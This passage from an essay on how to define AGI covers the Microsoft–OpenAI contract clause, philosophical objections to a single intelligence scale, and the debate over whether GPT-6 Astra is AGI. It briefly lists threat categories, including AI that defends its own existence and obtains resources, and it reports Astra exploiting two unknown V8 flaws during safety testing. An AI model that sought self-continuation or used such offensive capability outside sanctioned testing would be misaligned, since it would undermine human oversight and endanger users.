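Microsoft and OpenAI tried to use AGI as a condition in a contract. Willison (2026) traces the attempt in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, starting in 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft. OpenAI's 2018 Charter had defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a definition too vague for a court to apply easily. According to documents reported in December 2024, the companies agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI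 only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

Accountants can measure profit, but a high profit is not evidence of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

In October 2025 the companies turned to the independent expert panel described earlier. Microsoft (2025) announced that its right to use OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would continue until 2032 whatever the panel decided, so the panel's decision mattered less than before.

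The panel seems never to have been needed. In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contract's definition of AGI and its process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. But on 27 April they announced new terms, under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and notes that The Verge agrees. iClarified's *Microsoft and OpenAI Revise Partnership, Remove AGI Clause and Exclusivity* (2026) also reports that the amendment removed the clause.

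The best argument for a panel of experts is that they can consider cases the contract's drafters never foresaw. A written test may be easy to pass by a trick, which experts can notice. Courts rely on expert witnesses for much the same reason.

The panel still needs a definition of AGI. If the contract includes a full one, the panel only checks whether a system meets it. If it doesn't, the experts have to use their own. Suppose three members of a panel of five think that AGI must be able to learn from experience over months, and the other two think that excellent work on short tasks is enough. The panel would reject a machine that can do the short tasks but can't learn over months, by three votes to two. If someone with the other view replaced one of the three, the panel would accept the same machine. Both companies would also have had a great deal of money at stake in who sat on the panel.

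### Denying that there is one quantity

*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun as saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", and argues on similar grounds that humans aren't generally intelligent. The paper defines AGI as a system that can learn anything any agent could efficiently learn. There are tasks that no human can learn, so a human doesn't qualify.

The conclusion follows from the definition, but few people use "general" so strictly. A general hospital doesn't treat every disease, but we can still distinguish it from an eye clinic. If generality is a matter of degree, humans can be more general than a chess program without being completely general. With this reply, we can keep the word "general", but we would still need a way to say how general something is.

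Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no single scale can measure intelligence without arbitrary choices. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's summary definition.

1. There are very many possible goals and environments.
2. An agent can be good at achieving some goals in some environments and bad at others.
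3. To give the agent one overall score, we have to divide goals and environments into types and decide how much each type counts.
4. No way of doing this is uniquely correct, and equally plausible ways give very different scores.
5. So any single score for general intelligence is partly arbitrary.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence *familiar* and AI *strange*, meaning that AI combines strengths and weaknesses in patterns we don't expect from people. For example, researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that these programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite this finding against critics who take such mistakes as proof that the program understands nothing. People also make mistakes that would look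 absurd to a creature that didn't share them, such as seeing two equal lines as unequal in an optical illusion.

So neither one silly mistake nor one excellent score shows whether an AI system has general intelligence. This point is useful whether or not we accept the rest of the argument, because people infer too much from both.

Even if step 5 is right, some comparisons aren't arbitrary. In the table of scores, GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on seven, so any set of positive weights puts GPT-5 ahead in a weighted average. When each of two systems is better at something, their ranking depends on the weights, but it may still be the same under every set of weights that anyone would seriously defend. For example, a bacterium is better than a person at following a faint trace of sugar through water, but we would have to give that ability almost all the weight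 to rank the bacterium above the person. So someone can reject the single scale and keep much of the commonsense ranking, though not a precise ranking of people and language models.

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about g, the single factor that Spearman proposed. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without referring to that literature. People who score well on one test tend to score well on very different ones, which gives some support to the idea of a single quantity. But *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reports the objection that several causal explanations would produce the same correlations. If so, even strong correlations among machines' test scores would not prove that they have one underlying ability.

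### Can we remove the values?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have a further reason to doubt that anyone can measure intelligence neutrally. They regard intelligence as what philosophers call a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates. "Cruel" is a standard example, because calling someone cruel describes how they behave and also condemns it. On their view, calling behaviour intelligent is partly calling it good in some way, so people with different values will disagree about intelligence even if they agree about every fact.

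They find such values in many definitions of AGI. OpenAI's Charter counts only economically valuable work. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee, which requires a body. *Levels of AGI* leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, although they are no harder to test than mental ones. Most definitions also test one machine at a time, although people solve many problems together.

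The most important assumption behind goal-based definitions is that intelligence is only a means to an end. By Legg and Hutter's definition, an agent that fills the world with paperclips can be extremely intelligent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that intelligence might instead include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing and to object to bad ones. They say that choosing between these conceptions means choosing what sort of machines we want.

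Values influence which abilities researchers measure, but this doesn't make every measurement a value judgement. A farmer measures rainfall because crops matter to them, but someone with no interest in farming would measure the same amount. Similarly, a government that values the ability to plan a journey can measure how well a program plans journeys and publish a result that the government's opponents accept.

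The claim that intelligence is a thick concept goes further, since it makes values part of the word's meaning. A clever burglar is a problem for this claim because we can admire how someone planned a burglary while disapproving of the crime. Calling the burglar clever therefore seems to evaluate only how well the plan served its purpose. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues can answer that choosing to judge the burglar by the burglar's own goals already reflects the assumption they are questioning. Still, the example shows that people often use "clever" in this narrower way.

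If values enter the definition, it's better to state them than to hide them, but somebody must then choose whose values to use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the choice to be democratic and to include the people AI systems affect. A vote could make the choice legitimate, but it couldn't show that the chosen definition describes intelligence correctly.

### Dropping the word

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote for MIRI, recommend that people who disagree over a word try to state their disagreement without it. The title *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* refers to the party game Taboo, in which players have to convey a word without saying it or its obvious relatives. If one person says that a dog is intelligent and another denies it, the first might turn out to mean that dogs learn quickly and the second that they can't do algebra, in which case both are right and no disagreement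 remains.

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser mostly replaced "intelligence" with optimisation power and efficiency, which are still very broad. Hendrycks and colleagues give more specific replacements. Among the kinds of AI that they define separately from AGI are:

- *Pandemic AI*, which can design and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.
- *Self-sustaining AI*, which can operate indefinitely, obtain resources and defend its own existence.
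- *Recursive AI*, which can carry out all the research needed to create much more advanced AI without human help.
- *Replacement AI*, which does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people.

Any of these could arrive before or after AGI. A government worried about pandemics should therefore test for the first directly, because waiting for AGI might mean waiting too long.

Dropping the word "intelligence" also avoids misclassification. If we say only that a photocopier is excellent at reproducing examples, or that a bacterium is very good at leaving descendants, we don't contradict anyone's opinion about what is intelligent.

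One objection is that a replacement for the word "intelligence" needs the same kind of testing as the original. We still have to decide what counts as "much more advanced" AI, how many tasks are "almost all" tasks, and how much help from a human supervisor is too much. Someone might also choose tests because the results match their opinions about intelligence, and so still rely on the concept without naming it.

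This objection is right that new names still require judgement, but the judgements are usually easier to check. Biologists can say what would show that a pathogen is new and infectious, and they agree about this far more than people do about intelligence.

The more serious problem is that we can't use a list of abilities to predict performance on tasks outside the list. We can guess that an intelligent person would cope with a job they have never tried, but if we know only that a program can translate, write code and answer medical questions, we don't know how it will handle a fourth task. A word for a general ability is useful to the extent that such an ability exists, and we can't settle whether it exists by dropping the word.

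### Choosing by purpose

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) applies several kinds of definition to the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the paper finds that only a definition based on task performance supports the claim. Definitions based on levels of ability, human psychometrics or the learning of new skills don't support it, and an economic definition can't be used to judge it without evidence that AI is replacing workers. The result illustrates how two people using different definitions can reach opposite conclusions about the same system, but others still need to check it because Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone.

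The paper recommends asking which humans a definition uses for comparison, at which tasks and under what conditions. It also recommends asking who wrote the definition, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies the result and who may change the rule. The second set of questions matters most when the definition is part of a contract.

**A contract that needs a yes or no** should have a condition that someone can decide on a given date, even if one party is unhappy. "OpenAI achieves AGI" is a poor condition, and "the system completes 95% of these 500 tasks, which an outside laboratory keeps secret until the test" is much better. The parties can still use a panel if they give it a specific question. If they care mainly about certainty, they can do without any test of ability, as Microsoft and OpenAI did when they tied payments to a calendar year. The condition only needs to match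 what the parties want to happen, even if it doesn't match what anyone means by intelligence.

A profile with a human baseline works well for measuring progress because it shows researchers which abilities have improved. They should keep the tasks, the sample of people and the permitted tools the same from year to year, or changes in the method may be mistaken for changes in the system's abilities. A total score is convenient for a headline, but two systems with the same total can have quite different weaknesses.

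Universal intelligence, with its reference machine stated, suits a mathematician proving theorems about all possible agents better than a comparison with a sample of secondary-school graduates, because it connects to an existing theory of learning. The same researcher may need both kinds of definition. *From AGI to ASI* presents Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence, but uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Legg helped to write both the formula and Google DeepMind's new profile, which is consistent because the formula is for theory and the profile is for testing products.

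For a forecast of what a system can do, it's usually best to drop the word "intelligence". Aguilera Briones cites surveys in which experts gave 2047 as the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 as the date by which the full automation of labour becomes more likely than not. The two descriptions sound almost alike, but the dates are 69 years apart. Someone planning a pension system needs to know which one a forecast refers to, and a forecast of "AGI" could refer to either. A company deciding whether to use a particular system should test it on the company's own work, as Burnell and colleagues advise.

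### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, reports that the company did not officially call it AGI, but its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, he had already said so in March.

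Others disagreed. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes the researcher Gary Marcus complaining that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. Marcus offered a ten-point definition and said that Astra met only one or two of the points. ARC Prize, on whose benchmark Astra had achieved its most impressive result, also declined to call it AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, had said in advance that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, partly because the benchmark's games are closed and follow fixed rules.

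The claim is unproven by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because their project page gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so Astra has no official total. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. If Astra also can't retain what it learns, it would score at most 90 even with full marks on everything else, and so it isn't AGI by this definition.

Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores raise the same issue, because the higher one depended on OpenAI's software for managing the model's memory. Hendrycks and colleagues say that using a large working memory to make up for missing long-term storage is a "contortion" that can create an illusion of general ability. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, although they admit that this is like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. So even people who agree to measure AI against humans may disagree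 about which score counts.

OpenAI's Charter sets a different human standard by requiring AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares this standard with Astra's results. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. It scored 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows with many steps. These scores show that Astra often works without supervision, but without human scores on the same tasks, they don't show that it outperforms people. The tests also leave out physical work, which makes up a great deal of valuable work.

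Experts wouldn't have settled the question quickly, since Marcus, Kamradt and Brockman are all experts of a kind and don't agree. Some of the people making the claim also gain from it. Nvidia sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and OpenAI sells Astra. These interests are a good reason not to let either company certify the claim, though they don't make it false.

Brockman appealed to different judges: people looking back in a few years. He told reporters that they will probably say AGI arrived at about this time, and perhaps with this model. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, relaying the Financial Times, adds that he called AGI a vague idea that everyone defines differently. His forecast of what people will say could come true because Astra has general intelligence or because people start using the term more loosely. Future agreement would be better evidence if people first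 said what they expected of an AGI and then found that Astra could do it.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's position implies that the question has no single answer. Astra did far better than earlier models on ARC-AGI-3. Yet Live Science reports that it scored no higher at launch than its predecessor on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's overall index, and did worse on tests of customer support and scientific programming. If intelligence were one quantity and all these tests measured it well, the results should have improved together. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called his essay about the model "An Alien Mind", which is close to what Chilson and Schwitzgebel mean by strange intelligence. They would warn Astra's critics and admirers against inferring too much from its failures or from its near-perfect score on one set of games.

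Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would ask why intelligence should be judged by office work, programming and puzzles. A definition that gave more weight to caring for a child, or to refusing a harmful order, would need different evidence. But people with different values can still agree on what Astra scored on a given test.

Some of the dispute disappears if everyone stops saying "AGI". Brockman and Kamradt can agree that Astra learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, and that the games are simpler than the real world. They may still disagree about, for example, whether it could learn a new job over several months and remember what it had learned. That is a disagreement about facts, which an employer could help settle by giving Astra such a job.

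OpenAI's own safety decisions didn't depend on the word either. The company judged that Astra had crossed its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which Business Standard describes as the ability to find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and build working attacks largely unaided. OpenAI says that during testing the model found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The company then restricted the most dangerous abilities to a small group of approved users. Engineers could confirm the two flaws without deciding whether Astra was intelligent, though they can still argue about what counts as well defended.
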